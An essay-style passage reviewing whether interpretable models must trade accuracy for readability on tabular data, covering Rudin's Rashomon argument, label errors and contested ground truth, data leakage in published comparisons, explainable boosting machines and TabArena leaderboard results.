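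An analyst who tests models on held-out data will see the complex ones score worse than they did on the training data, and will move to a simpler class. Semenova and colleagues simulated this process on four datasets by adding noise and using held-out data to choose the depth of a CART tree. As the noise increased, the chosen depth fell, and with boosted trees, the chosen number of trees fell too.

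A simpler class tends to have a larger share of good models, because the number of bad models grows faster than the number of good ones as a class expands. With ten yes-or-no columns, there are 40 possible trees with one question, 12,960 full trees with two levels of questions, and about 849 million with three. Semenova and colleagues computed the share of good models, called the Rashomon ratio, for trees or linear models on 19 datasets, and it fell as the models became more complex. They also proved this for trees, under assumptions they consider typical of real data. An analyst who switches to a simpler class therefore finds many near-best models there, and perhaps an even simpler one among them.

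Noise can enlarge the Rashomon set even if the analyst stays in the same class. Semenova and colleagues looked at how often models in the set disagree with one another. If the lowest training error is e, then the average disagreement between two distinct sets of predictions is at most

2(e + θ)(1 − e − θ) + 2θ

With θ at 0.01, good models can disagree on at most 8% of cases when e is 2%, but on up to 45% when e is 30%. Because these figures are only upper limits, the researchers added random label noise of up to 25% to 12 datasets and counted the accurate trees. The number of accurate trees rose on average, and disagreement among them rose on most of the datasets. Disagreement hardly changed on two datasets, perhaps because they were already very noisy.

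They admit that the link between noise and large Rashomon sets rests mostly on experiments like these. They have no lower bound on the disagreement and have not shown that more disagreement means a larger ratio. They prove the link directly for ridge regression, a linear method that penalises large weights. Adding noise to its inputs has the same effect as a heavier penalty and raises the Rashomon ratio.

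Rudin now argues that whether the trade-off should appear depends on noise. A photograph of a chair always contains a chair, so its label involves no chance, and she accepts that enormously complex networks dominate vision and language. *Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) also mentions a noise-free case, in which a complicated function generates the labels. Rudin says that complex networks have had no impact on noisy problems because they can't. She concludes that with noisy outcomes the trade-off "does not exist".

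### From "likely" to "exists here"

That conclusion is stronger than the theorems support. Suppose there are ten yes-or-no conditions, with every combination equally common. The label is "yes" when an odd number of them hold, except that 20% of the labels are flipped at random. A full tree with ten levels has 1,024 leaves and, given enough data, is wrong 20% of the time. Any tree with nine levels or fewer is wrong half the time, a gap of 30 points even though the data are noisy. Noise makes the large tree harder to learn, and with a few hundred cases it would also do little better than chance, but noise doesn't make the small trees more accurate.

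The example is contrived, and Rudin's fuller statement excludes it. She requires both enough noise and simple functions that can approximate the complicated ones sufficiently well. But the disagreement is about whether simple functions can do that on a particular table. Dziugaite and colleagues see the Rashomon work similarly, as the case where restricting the class adds little approximation error compared with the estimation error it saves, and not as a general refutation of the trade-off.

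The example also shows that whether a pattern has an interpretable model depends on which forms count as interpretable. No small tree can express the pattern, but the rule "count the conditions that hold and see whether the number is odd" takes one line. A model can also be mathematically simple and still unreadable, so a proof that a simpler model exists does not show that a doctor could use it. A quadratic polynomial is simpler than a cubic one, but with 50 variables it has up to 1,326 coefficients.

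Rudin and colleagues concede that there is almost always a trade-off between accuracy and sparsity, particularly for extremely small models, but they argue that sparsity is only one component of interpretability. It usually is a component for tabular data, however, so the dispute there is about how small a model can get before the loss of accuracy matters. Rudin's own objective for fitting logical models such as rule lists includes this trade-off explicitly, since it minimises the training error plus λ times the size of the model. When λ is 0.01, the method accepts a loss of up to one percentage point of training accuracy to remove one rule.

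The theory's supporters sometimes word it more cautiously than Rudin does. The abstract of Semenova's doctoral thesis, *In Pursuit of Simplicity*, says only that a large Rashomon set "perhaps" contains the simple model someone wants. It also says the work formally shows that there is no trade-off for many datasets in high-stakes fields, but it doesn't claim this for all of them.

Critics point to cases where the interpretable model was less accurate. In *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026), a black box had an AUC of 0.917, against 0.900 for an additive model fitted to the same labels. Because post-hoc explanations let people keep the black box's accuracy and recover most of what the additive model would have shown them, the paper concludes that its results lean against Rudin but do not settle the matter. *Investigating the Duality of Interpretability and Explainability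 in Machine Learning* (2025) cites a comparison by Johansson and colleagues on 16 classification tasks from drug research. Opaque ensembles were more accurate than decision trees and rule lists, but the difference was limited.

These losses are real, and they count against any claim that the trade-off never appears in tabular data. The loss of 0.017 in the first case is almost the same as the gap between the rule list and the random forest in the stroke study. Neither one additive model's score of 0.900 nor the Rashomon argument settles whether another interpretable model could reach 0.917, so researchers would have to search for one.

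Rudin has proposed requiring companies to look for interpretable models. Under her stronger proposal, nobody could use a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performed equally well. Under the weaker one, any organisation that introduced a black box would have to report the accuracy of interpretable methods on the same problem. That would replace a general probability with a measured accuracy gap for each case. However, a cursory search with CART would provide very little evidence that the gap was unavoidable. Even a thorough search that failed would not prove it, since Rudin says accurate interpretable models can be hard to find even where they exist.

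## The case that accuracy claims need an undisputed ground truth

Rudin's weaker proposal would require companies to report the accuracy of interpretable methods alongside that of any black box. Both accuracies would be measured against the same labels. If some labels are wrong, or record something other than the target, the comparison shows which model agrees better with the labels, which may not be the model with more correct answers. People who hold the third view of the trade-off think this problem undermines the other two views.

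### The argument in steps

1. A model's accuracy score is the share of its predictions that match the labels.
2. On some problems, people disagree about whether the labels record the target.
3. Where labels and target differ, the model with the higher score may give fewer correct answers.
4. On such a problem, then, a higher score for the black box doesn't show that interpretability costs correct answers.
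5. Nor does an equal score show that interpretability costs nothing.
6. Until someone settles the dispute about the labels, nobody has shown either a trade-off or its absence on that problem.

No single author seems to have made this whole argument about interpretability, but each premise has a source. The first premise is close to a definition. Grote and Buchholz state it in a way that hides the difficulty, since they compare predictions with "the true values" and call accuracy the less controversial of the two concepts. The second premise comes from work on labels by Fazelpour, who points out that institutions often care about something ambiguous or contested, such as whether a child is "at risk", and have to substitute something they can measure. He notes that accuracy in the well-known trade-offs with fairness and with interpretability refers to the substitute, but he works out the consequences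 of a bad label only for fairness.

The statistician David Hand came closest to the third premise in *Classifier Technology and the Illusion of Progress* (2006), which warned that if researchers have the class definitions wrong, the reported advantage of sophisticated methods over simple ones may be wrong too. The contrast between simple and sophisticated methods is not quite the same as that between readable and opaque ones. Hand also concluded only that the advantage may be an illusion, when it could equally be larger than it looks.

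Cofone (2025), in *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, makes a complete version of this argument about fairness, based on the claim that accuracy is always relative to a chosen output variable. An employer who wants good employees may train a model to find candidates who resemble the current staff. A fairness constraint that lowers the model's score on resemblance might then lead the employer to choose better employees. Cofone concludes that there can be no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy. That conclusion is too strong, because a trade-off could exist even if accuracy is measured badly. The argument also applies only partly to interpretability. Fairness constraints often target the bias that distorts the labels, so there is some reason to expect them to help, whereas limiting a model to five variables doesn't target that bias.

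The sixth step is about evidence for a trade-off, which can exist without anyone having shown it. The step applies to each problem separately, so a dispute about hate speech doesn't affect claims about tic-tac-toe.

### Random errors shrink the gap

How much damage bad labels do depends on the pattern of the errors. Suppose the labels are yes or no, and a fraction e of them is wrong at random. A model that is right on a fraction a of the cases can match a label in two ways. Either both are right, which happens in a(1 − e) of cases, or both are wrong, which happens in (1 − a)e. Adding these gives

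measured accuracy = e + a(1 − 2e)

With a label error rate e of 20%, a black box that is right 90% of the time scores 74%, and an interpretable model that is right 85% of the time scores 71%. The black box still ranks higher, as it does whenever e is below one half, but the gap falls from 5 points to 3. Label noise always multiplies the gap by 1 − 2e. Detecting the smaller gap would take roughly 1/0.6², or 2.8, times as many test cases. At 38.5%, the top of the published range for label noise, a real gap of 5 points would appear as about 1.2 points.

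This matters for Rudin's claim that near-ties are common on noisy data, because wrong labels would produce near-ties even between models that differ. But much of what she calls noise is chance in the outcome itself. If a patient with a 10% risk of a stroke has one, the label "stroke" is correct. This kind of chance limits how well any model can predict, but the formula doesn't apply to it because the labels aren't wrong.

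The formula also assumes that errors are equally common among the true yeses and the true noes. Medical records probably omit an illness more often than they invent one. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 patients are ill and that the records miss 40% of those illnesses at random. Model A correctly classifies 180 of the ill patients and 720 of the healthy ones, while Model B correctly classifies 100 of the ill and 780 of the healthy.

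| | Right about the patient | Matches the record |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 90.0% | 83.6% |
| Model B | 88.0% | 88.0% |

Model A detects more cases of the illness, but 72 of its correct diagnoses count as mistakes. So label errors that are random within each class can still reverse an accuracy ranking.

They can't reverse a ranking by AUC unless the labels are worse than useless. Let α be the share of recorded positives that are really negative, and β the share of recorded negatives that are really positive. Some of the pairs that the AUC compares then contain two cases of the same true class, which a model orders correctly half the time, and a few are the wrong way round. Working through the combinations gives

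measured AUC = 0.5 + (1 − α − β)(true AUC − 0.5)

In the stroke study, the random forest led the seven-line rule list by 0.018. If one in twenty of the patients recorded as free of stroke had actually had one, and the omissions were random, the true lead would be 0.019. Random gaps in the insurance claims should therefore have little effect on the comparison. Gaps that depend on the patient could matter more, for instance if strokes in people who live alone are less likely to be recorded in a claim. Hand made a similar point in *Rejoinder*, telling critics who preferred to judge models by how they rank cases that uncertainty about how to define the classes affects that approach too.

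### Systematic errors can reverse the ranking

Labeling errors that follow a pattern in the inputs are worse than random ones, because a model can learn them. For example, if one hospital ward used a yes-or-no code backwards, all 100 of its labels in a dataset of 1,000 cases would be wrong.

| | Matches, other 900 cases | Matches, group of 100 | Score | Right about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
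| Complex model | 810 | 90 | 90.0% | 82.0% |
| Simple model | 792 | 20 | 81.2% | 87.2% |

Within the mislabeled group, a prediction that disagrees with the label is correct. The complex model is flexible enough to learn the ward's habit, so it gets only 10 of the 100 patients right. The simple model mostly applies the rule that works elsewhere and gets 80 right. It appears to be 8.8 points less accurate than the complex model but is actually 5.2 points more accurate. Splitting the records into training and test data doesn't expose the problem, because both parts contain the same mistake.

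This can happen even though the inequality that Dziugaite and colleagues use holds for the labels and for the target separately. The complex model that best matches the labels may not best predict the target, and a developer who has only the labels will pick the model that best matches them.

The example shows that a large gap in accuracy doesn't prove the higher-scoring model is better, even though nearly nine points across a thousand cases looks like a solid result. It doesn't show that interpretable models are better in general. An additive model with a separate term for the ward could learn the same mistake, and a black box that ignored the ward would then get the undeserved low score.

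Buijsman (2026), in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability*, describes an extreme case, a system that scores people's "criminality" from photographs of their faces. The system might pass a technical test of accuracy, although experts don't regard face shape as a reliable sign of crime. Developers have used arrest records to stand for crime and health costs to stand for medical need, which raises milder versions of the same worry.

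### From a finished game to a contested concept

Ground truths differ in how much room they leave for such errors. A rough order, from least to most, is:

| Kind | Example | How the label can miss the target |
|---|---|---|
| Formal check | Whether X has won a finished game of tic-tac-toe | A slip in the check, or a badly stated question |
| Direct measurement | Whether a patient died | Limits of the instrument, or of when and where people looked |
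| Proxy | A bicycle purchase, standing for ownership | The two are different things |
| Expert opinion | Whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart | Experts disagree with one another, and with themselves |
| Contested concept | Whether a post is hate speech | People disagree about what the target is |

Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026), in *Position*, give examples of how even the better kinds of ground truth go wrong. A catalogue of fresh craters on Mars listed a crater only if one photograph showed the spot without it and a later one showed it. The cameras measured the surface directly, but the catalogue must have missed some fresh craters because nobody had photographed the spot in time. In another case, software had processed a public set of MRI scans in ways that the dataset's documentation left out. This made the task artificially easy, and a model's performance fell by 47% on newly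 collected scans.

Their example of expert labels is a mushroom dataset that researchers have used as a benchmark for decades. The labels, edible or poisonous, come from a field guide. Whoever prepared the data labeled species of unknown edibility as poisonous and kept no record of which they were. A model that matched every label would have learned which mushrooms a cautious person should avoid rather than exactly which are poisonous, although the cautious labels may suit a forager better.

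The order is approximate. Purchase records could be a better guide to whether a customer owns a bicycle than the guess of an expert who has never met them, and a panel of experts who nearly always agree may be more reliable than a cheap sensor. Some ground truths are also hard to place in the table. For example, researchers have inserted artificial nodules into real lung scans so that they know the right answer for certain, but the artificial nodules may not look like real ones.

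Whether a customer owns a bicycle is a fact, even if the database doesn't contain it, so one model really is more accurate than another. Hate speech, in the last row, is different. If people can't agree on what it is, there may be no such fact until they choose a definition. It makes sense to say that neither side of the trade-off debate can be right or wrong only in that case. In the other rows, one side is right, but the evidence may be too poor to show which.

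MIT Sloan Management Review's *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* describes a health care organisation that tested five AI tools over eleven months. The tools came with impressive performance figures, but several did extremely poorly in the pilots. The researchers who watched the tests concluded that managers buying AI tools should start by examining the ground truth behind such figures.

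### When the experts disagree

One advantage of expert opinion over a proxy is that when several experts label each case, their disagreement measures how doubtful the label is. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, used this disagreement to work out how much can be learned from a score when the majority answer is treated as correct.

Their model treats each doctor's label as the toss of a weighted coin. If three of five doctors see a tumour on a scan and two don't, the majority label is "tumour", and a sixth doctor with similar training has about a 60% chance of agreeing with it. The sixth doctor's expected accuracy on 100 such cases is therefore 60%, however good a doctor they are, and their chance of scoring at least 80% is about 1 in 60,000. If nine doctors in ten agree on each case, that chance rises to over 99%. Random guessing scores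 about 50% on either set, so the doctor's expected lead over guessing is ten points on the disputed cases and forty on the others.

They checked this on 500 chest X-rays from Stanford that five radiologists had labeled and three others had read. Across nine findings, the three averaged 95% accuracy where the five had been unanimous and 63%, close to the coin-toss prediction, where the five had split three to two.

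The comparison with AI models is more relevant here. These are the figures for one finding, whether the image shows a support device such as a tube or a pacemaker. The model is Gemini 3, which Google has since superseded:

| Vote of the five labellers | X-rays | Other radiologists | Gemini 3 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 to 2 | 50 | 67% | 62% | 5 points |
| 4 to 1 | 105 | 90% | 77% | 13 points |
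| 5 to 0 | 345 | 98% | 72% | 26 points |

If every X-ray had been as doubtful as the first fifty, the radiologists and the model would have looked about equally good. The choice of images also affected the comparison between models. Gemini 2.5 did better than the newer Gemini 3 on the images the radiologists disagreed about, but worse on the ones they all agreed on.

Two of the other results are weaker than they look. For enlarged hearts, the radiologists and Gemini 3 nearly tied overall, at 0.68 and 0.66 on F1, a score that combines the share of positive cases a reader finds with the share of the reader's positive calls that are correct. On the unanimous X-rays they scored 0.70 and 0.35, which suggests a large difference that the overall scores didn't show. But only about six of those 162 images showed an enlarged heart, so the result depends on a handful of patients. The paper also reports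 a larger gap on agreed cases in about 200,000 mammograms. No additional doctor had read them, so Elangovan and colleagues simulated one by drawing at random from the labels that made up the ground truth, which means the simulated doctor couldn't be wrong when the labels agreed.

None of these comparisons involves an interpretable model, but the same arithmetic applies to any model. If a rule list and a deep network tie on cases where experts split three to two, we learn very little about whether interpretability reduces accuracy. Elangovan and colleagues advise researchers to report scores separately for each level of agreement, and not to rely on an overall figure below about 80% for a yes-or-no task. Their advice is for labels that rest on majority opinion. When a model predicts which patients will die, a score of 75% may instead reflect how much chance is involved.

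Scoring models only on cases where all the experts agree has drawbacks too. Those cases are probably the easy ones, so if a black box is better than an interpretable model mainly on the hard cases, this method will hide its advantage. The agreed labels can also be wrong, because five radiologists can all make the same mistake.

### Which disputes could change the result

Högberg and colleagues maintain that every ground truth is a human construction, a position that could undermine the whole argument. In their view, somebody chose what to observe, which instrument to use, which categories to offer and whom to ask, and choosing differently would have changed the answers. They deny that more data can remove this dependence.

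The main example Högberg and colleagues give is again from Mars. Researchers trained a model to sort the planet's surface into 14 types of terrain, and it was 74% accurate. They then regrouped the same pixels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was 92% accurate. Högberg and colleagues say that neither set of labels is right in itself, and that which one to use depends on whether the people choosing a rover's landing site need the finer distinctions.

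If that is true of all labels, no dataset has an undisputed ground truth. Requiring one would then rule out every comparison of accuracy, even between a neural network and random guesses from coin flips. Some comparisons are plainly sound, so the requirement must be too strong.

A sensible standard would allow some disputed labels. A dispute about the labels matters to the trade-off only if settling it could change which model is more accurate, or change the gap enough to affect the choice between them. With yes-or-no labels, correcting a label changes both models' scores equally if they made the same prediction. If their predictions differ, the correction takes a point from one model and gives a point to the other, so the lead changes by two. A lead of L cases therefore can't be reversed unless more than L/2 labels are wrong.

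Breiman's random forest classified about eight more of 155 hepatitis patients correctly than logistic regression did. That lead could disappear only if at least about four records were wrong about whether a patient died, all in the forest's favour, which is hard to believe. With more than two classes, the number of wrong labels must still be at least half the lead, so Breiman's gap of 11 percentage points on handwritten digits could vanish only if more than 5% of the digits were mislabelled. Hand himself accepted, in reply to a critic, that the ratio of two methods' error rates might be a sensible measure for reading zip codes.

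His own evidence shows where the test gives less comfort. He took ten datasets at random and compared linear discriminant analysis, perhaps the oldest formal classification method, with the best published result he could find for each. The old method achieved between 85% and 100% of the possible improvement over always guessing the commonest class. On the Pima diabetes data, for example, guessing was wrong 35.0% of the time, the linear method 22.1% and the best method 19.8%. Wrong labels on about 1.2% of the cases could be enough to wipe out that last difference. (Hand's percentages make the linear method look good. On another of the datasets it achieved 91% of the possible improvement and still made nearly six times as many errors as the best method.)

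*Elaboration on Two Points* (Holte, 2006), a reply to Hand, had already applied this kind of reasoning to a related problem. Developers often don't know how common each class will be in practice, or how much each kind of mistake will cost. Holte and a colleague combined these unknowns into a single number between 0 and 1 and plotted each model's expected cost over the whole range. On some Japanese credit records, a full decision tree was better below about 0.45 and a tree with just one question was better above it. To choose between them, a bank only needs to know which side of 0.45 its number is on. Holte conceded that the method doesn't cover some of the uncertainties Hand had raised, such as changes over time in what the members of a class are like.

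The same can be done for labels. In the hospital ward example, suppose that only a fraction q of the 100 suspect labels is wrong, and that the errors fall evenly across the two models' predictions. The complex model is then right on 900 − 80q cases and the simple one on 812 + 60q, so they are equally accurate when q is about 0.63. An auditor who rechecked a sample of the ward's records and found 20% of them wrong could say that the complex model is still more accurate, without settling the truth about every patient.

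Where people disagree about the concept itself, nobody can count the wrong labels, but researchers can score both models against each rival definition. Högberg and colleagues recommend something similar, building several ground truths for one problem and comparing the results. Suppose one terrain model's only mistake is to confuse fine sand with coarse sand on 20 patches in a hundred, and another's is to confuse sand with rock on ten. If fine and coarse sand have separate labels, the first model is 80% accurate and the second 90%. If they share one label, the first model's accuracy rises to 100% and the second's stays at 90%. The ranking in this example depends on the categories, so a claim about a trade-off has to specify them.

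Meeting even this weaker demand requires some idea of which labels may be wrong, and published comparisons of interpretable and black-box models seldom include one.

### Equal scores on doubtful labels

People who deny the trade-off may be tempted to use bad labels as an excuse whenever an interpretable model loses. The fifth step of the argument cuts against them as well. Return to the 1,000 cases with 100 wrong labels, and suppose that the two models tie:

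| | Matches, other 900 cases | Matches, group of 100 | Score | Right about the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 790 | 60 | 85% | 83% |
| Model D | 830 | 20 | 85% | 91% |

The tie hides an eight-point loss from choosing the interpretable model if model D is the black box, and an eight-point gain if model C is.

Grote and Buchholz repeat Rudin's statement that a model with three short rules is "equally accurate for recidivism prediction" as COMPAS, a commercial score that American courts use. They treat this as an example of a model being both accurate and interpretable. But two models that match re-arrest records equally often may not be equally good at predicting who commits another crime. The result still refutes the claim that interpretable models must do worse at predicting re-arrest.

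The Rashomon argument has the same limit. The models in a Rashomon set match the training labels about equally well, but they may not predict the target equally well. By the formula of Semenova and colleagues, two of them can disagree on up to 45% of cases when the lowest error is 30%. In principle, one could be right on almost all of those cases and the other on almost none, although about half of the labels on those cases would have to be wrong, all in favour of the same model. A difference of a few percentage points in accuracy would take far fewer wrong labels. But if the models agree on nearly every case, correcting the labels can't make their accuracy differ much, so a tie between them is good evidence that they predict the target about equally well, even when the labels are poor.

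## Tabular data: how large the gap is on benchmarks

Rudin's claim that interpretable models often match black boxes in accuracy is mainly about tabular data, where researchers have also run the most comparisons. The size of the gap depends heavily on which interpretable model and which black box they choose, and both kinds have improved a lot since the early comparisons.

### Diminishing returns

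Hand had an explanation for why linear discriminant analysis did so well on his ten datasets. Model-building has diminishing returns, so the simple methods that came first took most of the available accuracy. He illustrates this with a linear formula for an outcome whose variance is 1. Every input has the same correlation, τ, with the outcome, and every pair of inputs has the same correlation, ρ. With d inputs, the variance that the formula leaves unexplained simplifies to

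1 − dτ² / (1 + (d − 1)ρ)

If both correlations are 0.5, the first input explains 0.25 of the variance, the second adds 0.083 and the third 0.042. Each input is equally informative on its own, but later ones add less because they overlap with earlier ones. The total never exceeds 0.5, however many inputs the analyst adds.

Hand also cites an experiment in which Holte made predictions from a single variable, cut into ranges. On most of the datasets, these predictions were only about 3 percentage points less accurate than those of a full decision tree.

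The formula describes adding inputs to a linear model, so it is only an analogy for replacing a linear model with a black box. Linear models cannot fit some patterns, such as the colours of a checkerboard, though Hand considers such patterns exceedingly rare in real data. Friedman (2006), in *Comment*, replied that a method can be important progress even if researchers overhype it. Hand agreed that the advances had been substantial, but doubted that they were as great in practice as people often claimed.

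### Leaked answers

In 2019, Christodoulou and colleagues reviewed 71 studies that compared machine learning with logistic regression for predicting clinical outcomes. According to *Methodological conduct of prognostic prediction models developed using machine learning in oncology*, they found the evidence for machine learning's superiority inconclusive and the risk of bias high. A more recent viewpoint article, *Beyond Comparing Machine Learning and Logistic Regression in Clinical Prediction Modelling*, still describes machine learning's gains on clinical tabular data as inconsistent, and suggests that better data would help more than more complex models.

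"Inconclusive" could mean that the gap is small or that the studies measured it badly. In *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science*, a survey mainly about data leakage, Kapoor and Narayanan (2022) list 48 of the 71 studies as affected by errors. Leakage happens when a model's training or testing gives it an advantage that it wouldn't have in real use. For example, in one study of tissue images, the same patients appeared in both the training and test data, although the researchers' claim was about new patients.

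Leakage can inflate any model's score, but a flexible model often gains more from it. Suppose a fifth of the test rows are copies of training rows, and two models each get 80% of new cases right. A black box that has memorised its training data gets all the copies right and scores 84%. A logistic regression with five variables can't memorise individual rows, so it scores about 80%. The 4-point gap would disappear on new data, but in the test results it looks like accuracy lost to interpretability.

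Kapoor and Narayanan found that data leakage had inflated the advantage of complex models in political science, where several papers had reported that random forests and similar methods predicted civil wars far better than logistic regression. Of 124 papers, they examined the 12 that predicted civil war, used a separate test set and shared their complete code and data. Four contained errors, all published in leading journals, and they were the only four that claimed a large advantage for complex models. After the leaks were fixed, the advantage vanished in three of them, and in the fourth the lead in AUC fell from 0.14 to 0.01. The journal version, *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based science*, notes that the leaks had also affected the logistic regressions.

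None of the errors was visible in the papers' text. Kapoor and Narayanan had to go through the code, so they could not check studies whose code was private. They also found that nine of the 12 papers reported no measure of uncertainty when comparing models. One paper's test data contained only 11 outbreaks of war. Its model had an AUC of 0.85, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.66 to 0.95, too wide to rank it against the other models.

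The civil-war result removes one of the largest reported gaps, but it provides little evidence about fields with more data and cleaner tests, where a complex model's lead may be real.

### Fitting an explainable boosting machine

Most of these studies used logistic regression as the simple model. *General Pitfalls of Model-Agnostic Interpretation Methods for Machine Learning Models* (2020) recommends trying a generalized additive model before a black box, and measuring the gain from each step. The explainable boosting machine, or EBM, is a modern generalized additive model that builds its curves out of small decision trees.

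Take an invented bicycle-hire firm with four equally common kinds of hour:

| Hour | Actual rentals | Prediction from two curves | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-peak, cold | 100 | 75 | +25 |
| Off-peak, warm | 200 | 225 | −25 |
| Peak, cold | 300 | 325 | −25 |
| Peak, warm | 500 | 475 | +25 |

An EBM would reach the predictions in the third column like this:

1. It starts by predicting the average, 275, for every hour.
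2. It fits a small tree to the errors, and lets this tree use only the time of day. Peak hours turn out to be 125 above the average and off-peak hours 125 below. The method adds only a small part of that correction, say a tenth, so the time-of-day curve moves to +12.5 and −12.5.
3. It recalculates the errors and fits a tree that uses only temperature. Warm hours are 75 above and cold hours 75 below, so the temperature curve moves to +7.5 and −7.5.
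4. It goes back to the time of day and repeats the cycle, often thousands of times, until the error on held-back data stops falling. Here the curves settle near ±125 and ±75.
5. It adds up all the trees for each variable. The result is one curve per variable, and nobody needs to look at the trees again.

The small steps matter when inputs overlap, because if the method made the whole correction at once, it would credit the first variable with anything it shared with the second.

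Two separate curves can't fit this example exactly, because warm weather adds 200 rentals at peak times but only 100 off-peak. The EBM ranks pairs of variables by how much of the remaining error each pair could remove, then fits more small trees to the best pairs. A combined term for time and temperature removes all the error in the last column. In practice, the method also repeats the fitting on random samples of the data and averages the curves, which reduces the effect of chance variation.

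In *Fitting Explainable Boosting Machines in R with the ebm Package*, Greenwell stresses that the model's explanations are exact. The model consists of its curves, so adding up their values for a given case gives the prediction itself.

Pair terms make an additive model harder to read, though. In *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026), a model with pair terms, fitted to real bicycle-hire records, spreads the effect of the hour over one curve and seven two-dimensional surfaces. The paper proposes drawing separate curves for different conditions instead, such as one for working days and one for days off. On the bicycle data, this recovered 83% of the accuracy that the pair terms had added. In a test, 25 people answered questions more accurately from these curves than from plots of the surfaces. So even within additive models,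 there is a small trade-off between the accuracy of pair terms and the ease of reading a plain curve.

### Additive models against black boxes

Kruschel, Hambauer and colleagues (2024), in *Challenging the Performance-Interpretability Trade-off*, compared seven kinds of additive model with seven commonly used machine-learning models on 20 tabular datasets. They tuned every method extensively and cross-validated the results, which took 68,500 runs, an average of about 245 for each method on each dataset. They concluded that there is "no strict trade-off" between predictive performance and interpretability for tabular data. An earlier, smaller study, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, compared five additive models with six other methods on 12 datasets and found the additive models competitive.

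The careful tuning answers Rudin's complaint about comparing old, untuned simple methods with new black boxes. But the conclusion only rules out a strict trade-off. If black boxes won by a little on most of the 20 datasets and lost on a few, the trade-off would still be typical. With only 20 datasets, the choice of datasets could also affect the result.

*Comparison of generalised additive models and neural networks in applications* is broader, covering 430 datasets from 143 papers. Neural networks tended to do better on datasets that were larger or had more inputs, while additive models remained competitive on smaller ones. The difference was modest in many applications, and the neural networks' advantage has narrowed over time. The effect of dataset size fits the theory of estimation error, which favours the smaller model class when data are scarce.

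Averages like these hide a wide spread. Elhadri, Schlötterer and Seifert (2025), in *XNNTAB*, tested two interpretable methods and the boosted ensemble XGBoost on seven datasets. These are four of them, scored by F1 averaged over the classes:

| Dataset | Logistic regression | Decision tree | XGBoost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit | 0.701 | 0.645 | 0.716 |
| Customer churn | 0.601 | 0.735 | 0.750 |
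| Car ratings | 0.358 | 0.932 | 0.974 |
| Gesture phases | 0.224 | 0.448 | 0.638 |

On the car ratings, the gap is 0.616 if only logistic regression is tried, but a decision tree reduces it to 0.042. On the credit data, logistic regression does better than the tree and comes within 0.015 of XGBoost. Neither simple method gets close on the gesture data, which come from motion tracking and resemble raw signals more than the usual columns of a table.

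### The TabArena leaderboard

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built *TabArena*, a benchmark that they keep updating as new models appear and faults are found in the data. They kept only 51 of 1,053 datasets from earlier studies, excluding, among others, duplicates, images converted into tables, data with leaks that could not be reversed and tables generated by a formula. In one earlier benchmark, 39 of the 300 datasets met their criteria, and in another, none of the eight did.

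The original line-up had 16 models, including an EBM. The EBM's creators chose the range of settings to try for it, so the comparison should be fair to it. For most of the models, Erickson and colleagues tested the default settings and 200 random alternatives. They reported results for the default, the best version ("tuned") and a weighted combination of versions ("tuned and ensembled"). A combination of EBMs is harder to interpret than a single one, but the single tuned EBM does nearly as well as the combination.

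The leaderboard ranks models by Elo, a rating system best known from chess. Each dataset works like a match, which the model with the lower error wins. The ratings of two models give the expected share of matches that the first one wins:

1 / (1 + 10^(−gap/400))

where the gap is the first model's rating minus the second's. Equal ratings mean 50%, and a lead of 400 points means 91%. A random forest with default settings has a rating of 1,000 by definition.

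Elo counts wins without regard to their size. A model that beat the EBM by 0.0001 on nearly every dataset would have a far higher rating, though no user would notice the difference. Another measure, improvability, accounts for the size of the gap. On each dataset, it is the percentage by which the best method's error is lower than the model's. If the best error is 8 and the EBM's is 10, the EBM's improvability is 20%. The leaderboard averages improvability over all the datasets, and lower is better.

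By late 2026 the leaderboard had grown to 99 entries. Cheng, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *TabAbax*, reprint it in full. In this selection, all the models except the two at the top are tuned and ensembled, and the last column applies the Elo formula:

| Model | Kind | Elo | Improvability | Expected wins against the EBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kumo-Tabular | Tabular foundation model | 1,957 | 4.4% | 98% |
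| LimiX-2 | Tabular foundation model | 1,948 | 3.3% | 98% |
| RealMLP | Neural network | 1,476 | 15.1% | 78% |
| LightGBM | Boosted ensemble | 1,411 | 17.1% | 71% |
| EBM | Additive model | 1,254 | 20.6% | – |
| Random forest | Averaged trees | 1,173 | 22.7% | 39% |
| Linear | Linear model | 988 | 33.8% | 18% |

LightGBM should beat the EBM on 71% of datasets, but the improvability figures imply that its error is only about 4% lower on average. (This comes from dividing 79.4 by 82.9, the percentages of error that would remain. It is approximate, because an average of ratios isn't the same as a ratio of averages.) For yes-or-no outcomes, the benchmark's error is 1 minus the AUC. If the EBM had an AUC of 0.900, an error 4% lower would mean an AUC of 0.904, a gain for which few people would give up a readable model.

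The two leaders, by contrast, are tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained on a great many tables, often synthetic ones. Given a new table, such a network uses the labeled rows as context to predict the rest, without further training. By the same calculation, LimiX-2's error is about 18% lower than the EBM's, which would raise an AUC of 0.900 to about 0.918. Part of any model's error comes from chance and can't be removed. If that part were half of the EBM's error, LimiX-2 would have eliminated more than a third of the rest.

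RealMLP, a strong black box from the original line-up, has an error only 6% or 7% below the EBM's, so the gap has nearly tripled since 2025 because the black boxes improved. This is hard to reconcile with Rudin's statement that complex networks have had no impact on noisy problems. Erickson and colleagues kept only tables that came from real random processes, and complex networks now clearly perform best on them.

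Foundation models raise a new worry about leakage, since the real tables used to train them might include the test rows. TabAbax provides a partial check because Cheng and colleagues trained it entirely on synthetic tables, which means it can't have memorised any of the benchmark. It has an Elo of 1,676 and an improvability of 11.1%, which implies an error about 11% below the EBM's. Such leakage therefore can't explain the whole gap, although developers can still favour designs that happen to do well on a public leaderboard.

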